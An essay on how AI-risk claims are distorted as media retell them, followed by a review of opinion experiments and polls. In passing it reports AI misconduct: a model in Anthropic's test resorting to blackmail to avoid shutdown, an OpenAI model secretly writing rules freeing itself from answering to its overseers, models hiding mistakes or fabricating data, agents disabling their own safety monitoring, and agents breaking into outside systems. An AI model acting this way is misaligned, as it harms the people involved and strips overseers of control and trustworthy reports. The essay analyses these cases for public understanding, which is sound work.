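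The Philadelphia Inquirer described the experiment in half a sentence, writing that a chatbot "suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down". That is fair, but it leaves out the reassuring fact that the company was invented, and it doesn't say how often the chatbot did this. "Suggested it could" also understates the result, which is more concerning than the wording implies.

Drew Spartz made a video about the experiment for Species, his YouTube channel, which has more than 300,000 subscribers. The video flopped at first. Then he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and by his account it went on to reach 10 million views. He based the word on a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper. But the new title put that detail ahead of the main result, and people who saw only the title could easily have thought an AI had killed somebody.

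The change of title probably explains much of the video's success, although nobody tested the two titles against each other, and videos that start slowly can take off later for other reasons. In the Upworthy headline tests, an extra negative word raised clicks by only about 2.3%, so one word would need an unusually large effect to explain all of the video's success.

In November 2026 Joe Rogan discussed AI with the comedian Sam Tallent. According to TSN's *Война людей и нелюдей*, a Ukrainian report based on the Daily Mail's, he said that several frightened technology insiders had warned him that advanced systems could deceive people, and even blackmail them to avoid a shutdown. The report doesn't name a study, but Rogan or the insiders may have had Anthropic's experiment in mind. If so, listeners heard a published result, which anyone could look up, as a private warning from insiders they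 couldn't question.

The story then reached the Middle East. *تحذير من حرب محتملة مع كائنات غير بشرية!* (2026), from the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria, and Lebanon24's *تحذير جديد يتعلّق بالذكاء الإصطناعيّ* have nearly identical Arabic text, which Lebanon24 credits to Russia Today. Both call Rogan's informants "leakers", which suggests they were revealing secrets. All three reports repeat one conversation between a podcast host and a comedian, but somebody who read them all might think three newsrooms had confirmed the claim.

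| Version | Kept | Lost | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Inquirer's summary | blackmail to avoid shutdown | the invented company, how often it happened | nothing |
| Title of the Species video | a detail from Anthropic's paper | "blackmail", the main result | prominence for "murder" |
| Rogan, in TSN | blackmail to avoid shutdown | any sign that this was a test | frightened insiders |
| Rogan, in Alsumaria and Lebanon24 | blackmail to avoid shutdown | any sign that this was a test | "leakers" |

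### The model that "doesn't answer to humans"

A case from September 2026 is easier to check because newspapers printed what the model wrote. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents in which models hid mistakes or made up data, among other things. In one, a model in training secretly wrote itself personality instructions under which it did not answer to corporations or governments.

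TMZ's headline *OpenAI Announces Even More Rogue Incidents, Said It Doesn't Answer to Humans* (2026) changed the model's "corporations or governments" to "humans". The change is fairer than it looks, because RMF24's *„Nie odpowiadasz przed rządami”. Bot AI napisał manifest, który zaniepokoił ekspertów*, a Polish report, prints a longer passage that includes the model's instructions to itself to treat the user as an equal and feel no duty to be subordinate. But the same passage adds that both might benefit from exchanging information, which hardly suggests hostility to humans in general.

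The next change is harder to defend. In the headline of Italiano (2026), *New OpenAI Report Reveals AI Model Rewrote Its Own Rules*, the model declares its loyalty to "The Natural World... Over Human Civilization". In RMF24's translation, the model's output includes a promise to defend the art of human culture, and the next sentence puts nature above the "artificial constructs" of human civilisation, a view many people hold.

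Reid Cherlin, who writes for the podcast *Pod Save America*, called the passage hard evidence that something that corrects mistakes in our emails might one day decide to kill us. The passage contains nothing about killing anyone. OpenAI still had good reason to report it, because a model that secretly writes its own instructions is a problem whatever the instructions are.

### Did OpenAI remove its safeguards?

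News reports also differed on another claim Rogan made in the same November episode. According to TSN, he was worried that OpenAI seemed to be weakening some of the mechanisms that keep its systems from inventing information or getting around restrictions. In the Arabic reports, the claim was that OpenAI had already removed key features that stopped its programs from making things up or cheating to reach their goals. This is a stronger accusation and needs much more evidence.

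OpenAI's own documents mostly describe safeguards it added. Under rules OpenAI described after the Hugging Face attack, staff who receive an alert about a model's behaviour have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After 7 August, OpenAI extended it to every use of its newer model Astra with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

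OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates the launch of Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, to 9 November, the same day as Alsumaria's story. Nine days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company announced that it now monitored most uses of its models, inside and outside the company. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company would be unlikely to announce on its news page that it had dropped a safeguard.

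Rogan's claim is partly true. OpenAI has admitted that the models behind the Hugging Face attack were "operating under reduced safeguards" when they broke into other organisations' systems. But the company had reduced the safeguards for a hacking test, and the model mainly responsible was an unreleased internal research model. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reported two cases from October in which the agents themselves had switched off monitoring. A listener could easily garble that story into Rogan's version, but there is no evidence that Rogan did.

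OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts and found that the absolute prohibitions had not changed and that honesty was one of five central values. However, OpenAI had let users override a rule about controlling side effects, and had cut or played down passages about kindness and loving humanity. These changes could reasonably be called a weakening, but they did not remove a rule against making things up.

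The September disclosures show that OpenAI's models still make things up, so Rogan was right about the problem. A safeguard that fails can look just like one that the company removed, but the company could quickly restore a removed safeguard, whereas it would have to invent a better one to replace a safeguard that doesn't work.

### The November outages

Later that month Rogan talked to Bob Gymlan, who makes YouTube essays about Bigfoot and other mysteries. Microsoft's services had failed on 12 November, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration had grounded flights across the United States. Banks and the National Security Agency had trouble too. Rogan thought there was a great deal of evidence that "something is happening that they're not totally in control of".

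RadarOnline's *Joe Rogan Sounds Alarm Over Major 'Worldwide' Tech Outages* (2026) gives the official explanations for the outages. Microsoft blamed a software bug that caused a surge of network traffic and overwhelmed its servers. The transportation secretary blamed a faulty router installation. The NSA called its trouble a temporary degradation during routine maintenance, and the banks' problems were mostly attributed to their own software.

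None of these explanations involves AI. They don't disprove Rogan's suspicion, because officials might prefer a dull explanation to an embarrassing one, and nobody has publicly confirmed whether the NSA's outage had anything to do with a cyberattack. But the only evidence he offered was that the failures came close together, which is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 50 large systems each have one serious outage a year, at random and independently. Four or more would fail in about 13% of fortnights, or roughly three times a year, with no common cause.

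Rogan was also more careful than "alarm" suggests. He asked whether he was "being duped" by one of the stories he had heard, and told Gymlan he was nervous but not scared.

Rogan had a stronger case in September, when he told the comedian Sam Morril that AI systems were "breaking into websites" and asked what would happen when they took over the power grid. indy100's *Joe Rogan shares his fears over the future of AI* notes that the episode came out the same week OpenAI apologised after one of its agents breached an Australian government website. He could have cited that breach and the Hugging Face attack in November, since both were real intrusions. The outages he cited instead were a much worse example, and a listener who learns that a router grounded the planes may start to doubt the intrusions as well.

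### Critics who answered the wrong claim

People who dismiss the danger have also changed claims when retelling them. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) complained that the press was full of mischaracterisations of Bostrom and the famous people who had endorsed him. He singled out opinion pieces that tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing what the AI of the day couldn't do.

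A list of things computers couldn't do in 2015 doesn't answer Bostrom, who had never claimed that existing programs were dangerous. He thought human-level machines had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century but might come much later, and that the outcome could be extremely good or as bad as extinction. He concluded that the subject was "worth a closer look". As Brundage puts it, highly intelligent machines may be decades away or more, but keeping them safe is hard enough to justify starting the research now.

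One of the articles Brundage cites, from Business Insider, promised seven reasons why Musk was wrong to believe that intelligent robots "will one day kill us all". Musk's tweet had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The headline writer replaced a possibility with a certainty, which is much easier to refute. Musk deserves some of the blame, because his talk of summoning demons made it easier for people to miss the word "potentially". Some critics may have known Bostrom's argument only through Musk.

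Brundage took some objections to the book seriously, and they target steps that Bostrom's argument needs. Bostrom had modeled the speed of a machine's improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the machine can do the work itself, the effort grows with its ability, and progress could keep accelerating. The researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that putting more money into a technology makes it advance faster and found surprisingly little. If extra effort produces little extra progress, the machine's own contribution may not matter much.

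Yoshua Bengio, who was still unworried in 2015, made a similar objection about the bottom of the fraction. He suspected that AI might hit a limit because the complexity of the problems grows exponentially, and that human intelligence might face the same limit. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. Bengio could have been wrong, but Bostrom would have had to answer his objection, whereas he could have ignored the article about seven reasons.

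### One survey, several numbers

The meaning of a number can also change in retelling, often even when the figure is quoted correctly. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers several differently worded questions about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reproduces one of them, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

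Both figures are correct. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, while the mean is their sum divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers can pull it far above the median. If five researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16%. From the same answers, a campaigner can report that AI researchers see about a one-in-six chance of catastrophe, and a sceptic can report that the typical researcher says one in twenty.

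Other details disappear even more easily, including the fact that 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers answered this wording. The question had no deadline, so "5% within ten years" would be made up. It also covered futures in which people survive but are left powerless, so a headline about a 5% chance of extinction describes a narrower question than the one researchers were asked.

The Philadelphia Inquirer writes that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species. A researcher could agree with that and still answer 5% in the survey, because the survey didn't ask whether the danger was imminent.

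In March 2026 Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put an adapted version of the researchers' survey question to people who had come to hear Soares speak at Harvard. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both of their surveys was in the 40% to 60% range. Someone comparing this with the researchers' 5% might conclude that the public was ten times as worried as the researchers, or that concern had risen tenfold in three years.

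Neither conclusion follows. The audience members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. They picked from seven ranges instead of writing a number, and Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Kestin and Soares acknowledge all of this in their paper and call the comparison limited.

The added instruction alone could make a large difference. Someone might put the risk at 50% if nobody restrains the companies and 5% if governments do, and think there is a 60% chance that governments will act. Her overall estimate would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%. She could honestly tell one pollster 50% and another 23% without changing her mind.

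### What simplification is good for

Jeffrey Ladish was right to steer the Frame Fellowship's creators away from jargon, because an accurate video informs people only if they watch it. Spartz could fairly tell his critics that millions of people heard about Anthropic's experiment because he changed one word.

But "blackmail" was already a plain word, so "murder" made people more likely to click without making the experiment easier to understand. More clicks are a separate benefit, with a separate drawback. A story can be vivid without changing the claim. Brundage quotes Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, whose example is a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" that might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". The image is at least as lurid as Spartz's title, but it conveys the whole argument, because a listener can see which instruction the machine followed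 and why the result is horrible.

When people treat a forecast as an assurance and it fails, even those who were careful can lose credibility. After METR's November report on how fast AI was speeding up AI research, some forecasters said there was a real chance that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. In *AI #194*, thezvi asked readers not to treat such predictions as assurances, and expected that if 2027 turned out to be ordinary, some people would declare everyone who had warned about it discredited.

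He accepts that the forecasters should lose some credibility in that case, but how much depends on what they said. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI transforms the world in 2027, and a sceptic gives 1%. If it doesn't happen, the result favours the sceptic by only about 1.4 to 1, because the sceptic had put 99% on that outcome and the forecaster 70%. But if a video turns "30%" into "it's coming in 2027", most viewers would hear something like 99%. They would then be judging the forecaster by a prediction he never made, one that left only a 1% chance of no transformation, and the same result would count against him by 99 to 1.

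Creators who believe the warning therefore have a selfish reason to be accurate. Plain language and stories are useful, and so is an eye-catching title if it accurately describes the main finding. A title that says "murder" misdescribes a blackmail experiment, even though the word came from the paper.

A reader who meets a retold claim can check most of it with a few questions:

1. Did this happen in a test or in the world?
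2. How often did it happen, and out of how many tries?
3. Did the original source write "could", "did" or "will"?
4. Can anyone look up the original, and do the other reports all come from it?
5. If there is a number, what event does it cover, by when, on what assumption, and whose answer is it?

TSN's story about Rogan also reports that Soares puts the risk of AI destroying humanity within ten years at more than 50%. TSN doesn't state what the estimate assumes, so readers can't tell whether Soares was describing the future he expects or, as in the title of his book, what follows if someone builds superhuman AI.

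## What experiments show about audiences' beliefs

Survey experiments can measure how warnings about AI affect people's beliefs, whereas sales, views and signatures show only how many people encountered the warnings. Researchers assign people to groups at random, show each group different material and compare their answers. Random assignment should make the groups similar beforehand, so a difference afterwards probably comes from the material.

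### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

Critics of the warnings often say that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any answers.

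In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, or how much it would matter if it happened.

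After the extinction headlines, people rated AI as somewhat more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale the rise was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly what you would see if a quarter of the readers moved up one step and everyone else stayed put. If the distraction hypothesis is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. Mostly they didn't:

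| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, five-point scale | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, ten-point scale | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen, ten-point scale | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first of these figures, +0.18, is statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. They had registered 69, so at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects even if the headlines did nothing.

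The 0.42-point drop in perceived impact is the only result that favours the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly misses significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi found a small rise instead. The plausible range, calculated from their published figures, is about −0.18 to +0.40, so a drop as big as the earlier one is unlikely. But half of the people in the second experiment were British, and each rated only one statement about present harms rather than all of them. Some distraction is therefore still possible under those conditions.

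A reader can therefore become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias or jobs. But the distraction hypothesis is also about institutions. Senate committees and foundations have limited time and money, so attention to extinction could still displace attention to other harms. Experiments that show people headlines can't test Merve Hickok's complaint that money has polarised policymakers over AI safety, which could be right even if no newspaper reader was ever distracted.

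In the University of Zurich's press statement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes denies only that discussion of long-term risks "automatically" comes at the expense of present ones. The statement's title is imprecise, because people rated existential outcomes as less likely than present harms but thought the two would matter about equally if they happened. Surprisingly, extinction scored no higher than biased decisions, possibly because of the scale. Someone who gave mass unemployment a 9 could rate human extinction only one point higher.

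### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. The event lasted about an hour and was much more like a podcast interview than a headline, which people read in a few seconds. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

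About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Among those 89, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Respondents also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little about the subject.

| Earlier knowledge of the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
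|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about it before. The 12-point rise among newcomers is a rough figure because people ticked ranges, and the midpoints of the middle ranges are 20 points apart. If nine of the 15 each ticked the next range up, the mean would rise by 12 points.

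Neither of the two self-described experts became more worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's objection that language models trained on human writing might be easier to align, but two people are weak evidence for that explanation. The pattern across the other groups is firmer, but the survey asked about earlier knowledge only after the talk, and people who had just heard several new arguments might well have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand.

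Another 40 people took the first survey but have no matching second one, and leaving them out probably makes the effect look bigger than it was. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate falls from 29 of 89 (33%) to 29 of 129 (22%), and the average rise falls from 6.4 points to 4.4. Including them would be unlikely to turn the rise into a fall, though. For as many people to have lowered their estimates as raised them, 23 of the 40 would have had to lower theirs, compared with only 6 of the 89 who stayed in the sample.

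The lack of a control group is a more serious problem, because everyone who answered had heard Soares. People who have just listened for an hour to a man who plainly hopes they are worried may choose a higher answer out of politeness or because they can guess the survey's purpose. The poll was anonymous, which reduces this pressure, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity can't remove it.

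They report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, based on the 35 answers that changed, 29 of them upward. The ratio compares the explanation that upward and downward changes were equally likely with the explanation that 83% of changes would be upward, the share that actually occurred. It is a good reason to reject the first explanation, but it doesn't show whether people were persuaded or being polite, since both would push answers upward.

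Soares gave the talk, co-wrote both the book and the study, and runs MIRI, which raises money for such warnings. Kestin, his co-author, moderated. They disclose all this, and anyone can redo the arithmetic from their tables, so the design is a bigger concern than false numbers. A researcher with no stake in the book would probably have wanted a second audience that heard a different talk.

### Experts who read the argument

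Ten self-described experts are too few to show how experts respond. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and gave each a randomly chosen text to read. Three of the texts were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence.

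Before and after reading, people rated their agreement with nine statements, for example that we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly. Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but too little for Field to claim an effect, and the emotional warning produced much the same responses as the WIRED article. Field suggests that experts have settled views of AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and resist changing them.

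The experiment is too small to show whether that is true. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups that small. About 90% of the people Field emailed never replied, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI safety or unusually annoyed by it.

The survey also shows that many AI researchers know little about the argument. Only 21% said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. (Field writes in the abstract that 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed figures.) People who knew such terms tended to be more worried, and Field concludes that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But worried people have more reason to learn the terms, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on AI safety. Only the survey's randomly assigned reading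 could have shown whether learning the argument makes experts worry, and it produced no clear result.

Some readers had reasons for being unmoved. One complained that the text they read extrapolated naively from a graph, and compared this to assuming that transistors will keep shrinking forever. More familiarity with the argument wouldn't remove that objection.

### News articles, videos and a "Doomsday" packet

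Members of the public change their answers more readily, at least within a single survey. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people a news article or a video about AI. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

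One of the more effective videos was a CNN report with Stephen Hawking in its title. A reader of the summary attributed its success to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another reader pointed out that most of the video is an interview with James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not been especially effective.

The Existential Risk Observatory ran a second round in April 2023 with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven items. Its *AI X-Risk in the News* reports that an article by Yudkowsky in Time raised the mean estimate by 11 points, the most of any item. Another Time article raised it by only about 4 points, while a Fox News video and an item from The Economist each raised it by roughly 8. These results fit poorly with the group's suggestion that reputable outlets persuade people better. With 50 people per item, a few very high answers could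 account for differences of this size.

Neither round had a control group, and the main measure counted anyone who became less worried as showing "no effect". In a small pilot by Noah Wilson, 79% of people said they had become more concerned after spending about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. This is even weaker evidence, because asking people whether a warning affected them encourages them to say it did.

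Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger and more careful experiment, mainly to test whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, as critics of AI journalism often assume. They gave 718 Americans with no background in computer science seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of the texts said, for example, that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other half referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures, and the result for the other was inconclusive.

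Another 97 people read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. It contained a paper on catastrophic AI risks, the New York Times report on Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail experiment. Afterwards, their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

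Surprisingly, people agreed slightly less, by 0.14, with statements about the danger of losing control of AI after reading the packet, though Hou and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. The questionnaire probably explains the drop. To avoid repetition, the researchers used different statements before and after the reading, and the second set was more extreme. The first set included the mild suggestion that people might rely too heavily on AI, and the second that humans might be unable to turn it off.

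Readers of the neutral packets therefore show what would have happened without the warnings. Their agreement fell much further, by 0.29 to 0.75. Compared with them, the Doomsday readers look more worried about losing control, not less. Hou and colleagues don't report a test of that comparison, so it is only suggestive, but it shows how badly a before-and-after figure can mislead without a control group. Kestin and Soares avoided this problem by repeating their questions word for word, but they had no neutral audience to reveal others.

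### Which warnings people say would move them to act

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier research found that extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI.

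One study tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes covering jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important. Jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

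These results show which messages people preferred. The study didn't measure whether any message changed a belief or produced a signature. Some theme had to come last, so ranking last doesn't mean a theme had no effect. Each theme was also tested with only three sentences. Mental health scored badly largely because of one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have been about average. Extinction might also have scored higher with better sentences.

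In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but seldom saw the danger to their jobs as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The theme of jobs did best in the test, but people may find it compelling and still not raise it with their representatives.

Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the answer because they want the public to demand regulation of AI. They argue that campaigners should win that support by talking about jobs and children, the approach Seismic favours. They consider extinction a real danger, but they think people recoil from reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers outside their own experience. All three explanations are plausible, but the message test didn't measure any of them.

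The test is a reasonable warning to MIRI about its blunt approach, but a one-line message is a poor substitute for reading a book or spending an hour listening to its author. The test also doesn't show that a more concrete message would get campaigners what they want. A law that funded retraining might satisfy people worried about their jobs but do nothing to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

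### From one hour to several years

A brief search found no experiment that used a whole podcast episode or a feature film, and none in which researchers questioned participants again weeks later. In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory listed podcasts, documentaries and long-term effects as subjects for future research.

| Study | What people read, saw or heard | Comparison | When researchers asked again |
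|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | five headlines | people who read none | same session |
| Kestin and Soares | about an hour of talk and questions | none | same evening |
| Field | one short text | readers of a neutral article | same session |
| Existential Risk Observatory, both rounds | one article or video | none | same session |
| Hou and colleagues, "Doomsday" packet | seven or eight pages | possible with readers of neutral texts | same session |

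The gap matters because the effect of years of listening depends on how much of each hour's effect lasts. Suppose an evening like the one at Harvard adds 6 points to somebody's estimate, and they hear something similar every month for a year. If nothing faded and each hearing added as much as the first, the total would be 72 points, which is impossible because it would take the average member of that audience past 100%. If half of the accumulated rise faded before each new hearing, it would level off at about 12 points. If all of it faded, it would never exceed 6. The Harvard result doesn't rule out either of the last two cases.

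Experiments also give people material they didn't choose. Podcast listeners pick the show, can switch it off, and also hear from other guests and from friends. A regular listener who trusts the host may be easier to persuade than a stranger paid to read a headline. But people who would never choose the show don't hear it, so the average effect on randomly chosen readers could be too low for the show's audience and too high for the country.

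In the Harvard audience, people who already knew a great deal about the argument arrived with estimates much like those of people who knew little. This suggests that years of reading and listening don't steadily raise people's estimates, or the well-informed would have arrived with much higher ones. They may have met good replies to the argument, or their early alarm may have worn off. Or perhaps the comparison is misleading, because newcomers who come to an evening about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusually worried to begin with.

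To choose between these explanations, researchers could pay randomly selected people to follow a show such as *Doom Debates* for six months, pay others to follow a show about something else, and question both groups again a few months after the payments stopped. They should also ask everyone to explain the argument in their own words, which one of the *Bankless* hosts couldn't fully do.

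## Whether media attention has changed public opinion

Americans became much more uneasy about AI between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Several national measures have hardly moved since then, despite three years of alarming podcasts, books and resignations.

To show whether media attention has changed public opinion, pollsters need to repeat a question in the same words, because small changes in wording shift people's answers. Few polls about AI do this, and most record opinion at a single moment, according to Our World in Data, a site that collects long-run statistics. News reports also tend to merge four things that polls measure separately: general unease about AI, the belief that it could end humanity, how that belief ranks among other worries, and support for slowing development.

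### General unease

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38% were more concerned than excited. By early August 2023, the figure was 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

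The total stayed flat because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks these changes down by age.

| More concerned than excited | December 2022 | Summer 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |
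| All adults | 38% | 52% | 52% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Warnings that frightened everyone who heard them would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Podcasts and TikTok may have frightened young people in particular, but the job market may have done so too. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

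In Gallup's surveys, by contrast, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The recent rise therefore returned the figure to about its 2023 level. Opinion changed most among adults under 30, of whom 47% now see more harm than good, up from 30% in 2023. Two pollsters asking different questions found this shift among young adults, so it is the best-supported trend in these surveys.

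### The belief that AI could end humanity

In April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In November, after Hinton had left Google and the Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction, YouGov got a slightly lower figure, 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, which used the same words, found 36%. Differences between samples may explain part of the drop. The polls show no sign that concern about extinction grew in those 20 months, even though the warnings had become famous and the technology kept improving.

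YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares levels of concern in 2023 and September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

Reuters and the pollster Ipsos found no such rise over a shorter period. In early October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *The AI Doc*, the attack on Hugging Face and the AI industry's most widely viewed resignation all came between the two polls.

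The two series are compatible if most of the change among liberals came before August 2025. They could also both be right because their questions cover different things. Someone may have thought for years that AI could escape control and only recently begun to worry about it.

Media attention alone can't easily explain the split between liberals and conservatives, since both groups had plenty of chances to hear the warnings. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and embraced the AI industry, which may have given liberals a new reason to distrust it. This is conjecture, but it would explain why conservatives' views didn't change.

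### How 70% can agree while few think about it

In July 2023, 70% of respondents in an American poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Because the pollster raised the subject, the figure does not measure how many people were already thinking about extinction. Respondents also did not have to say what they would give up for this priority or which other priorities it should displace.

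People call many dangers likely when a pollster lists them. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A parent who thinks a kidnapping is extremely unlikely can still be very concerned about it, because the outcome would be so terrible. Pollsters would learn more about how much people think about AI and extinction by asking an open-ended question about what worries them.

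Rankings better show how much existential risk worries people relative to other concerns, and it came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking. This is consistent with the large percentages who say they are concerned about it, because a person can worry about extinction but worry more about rent. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% saw it as a risk to humankind. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

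Which concern ranks last also depends on which concerns a survey includes. When Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies, tested 16 concerns about AI, the suffering of AI systems came last by a clear margin.

### Support for slowing down

Three polls in September 2026 asked Americans about the pace of AI development and got quite different answers.

| Pollster | What people could choose | Result |
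|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | slowing down is good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Public First, for Politico | pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac | four options | 47% slow down, 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety |

The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and the Politico figures from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Support for at least slowing AI development ranges from about half of the public to more than three quarters, depending on the answer options offered. Treating Quinnipiac's 77% and an earlier pollster's 50% as a single trend would therefore falsely suggest a surge in support.

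CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it, but most also thought the United States should develop AI faster than China. Doing both would be hard unless China slowed down too.

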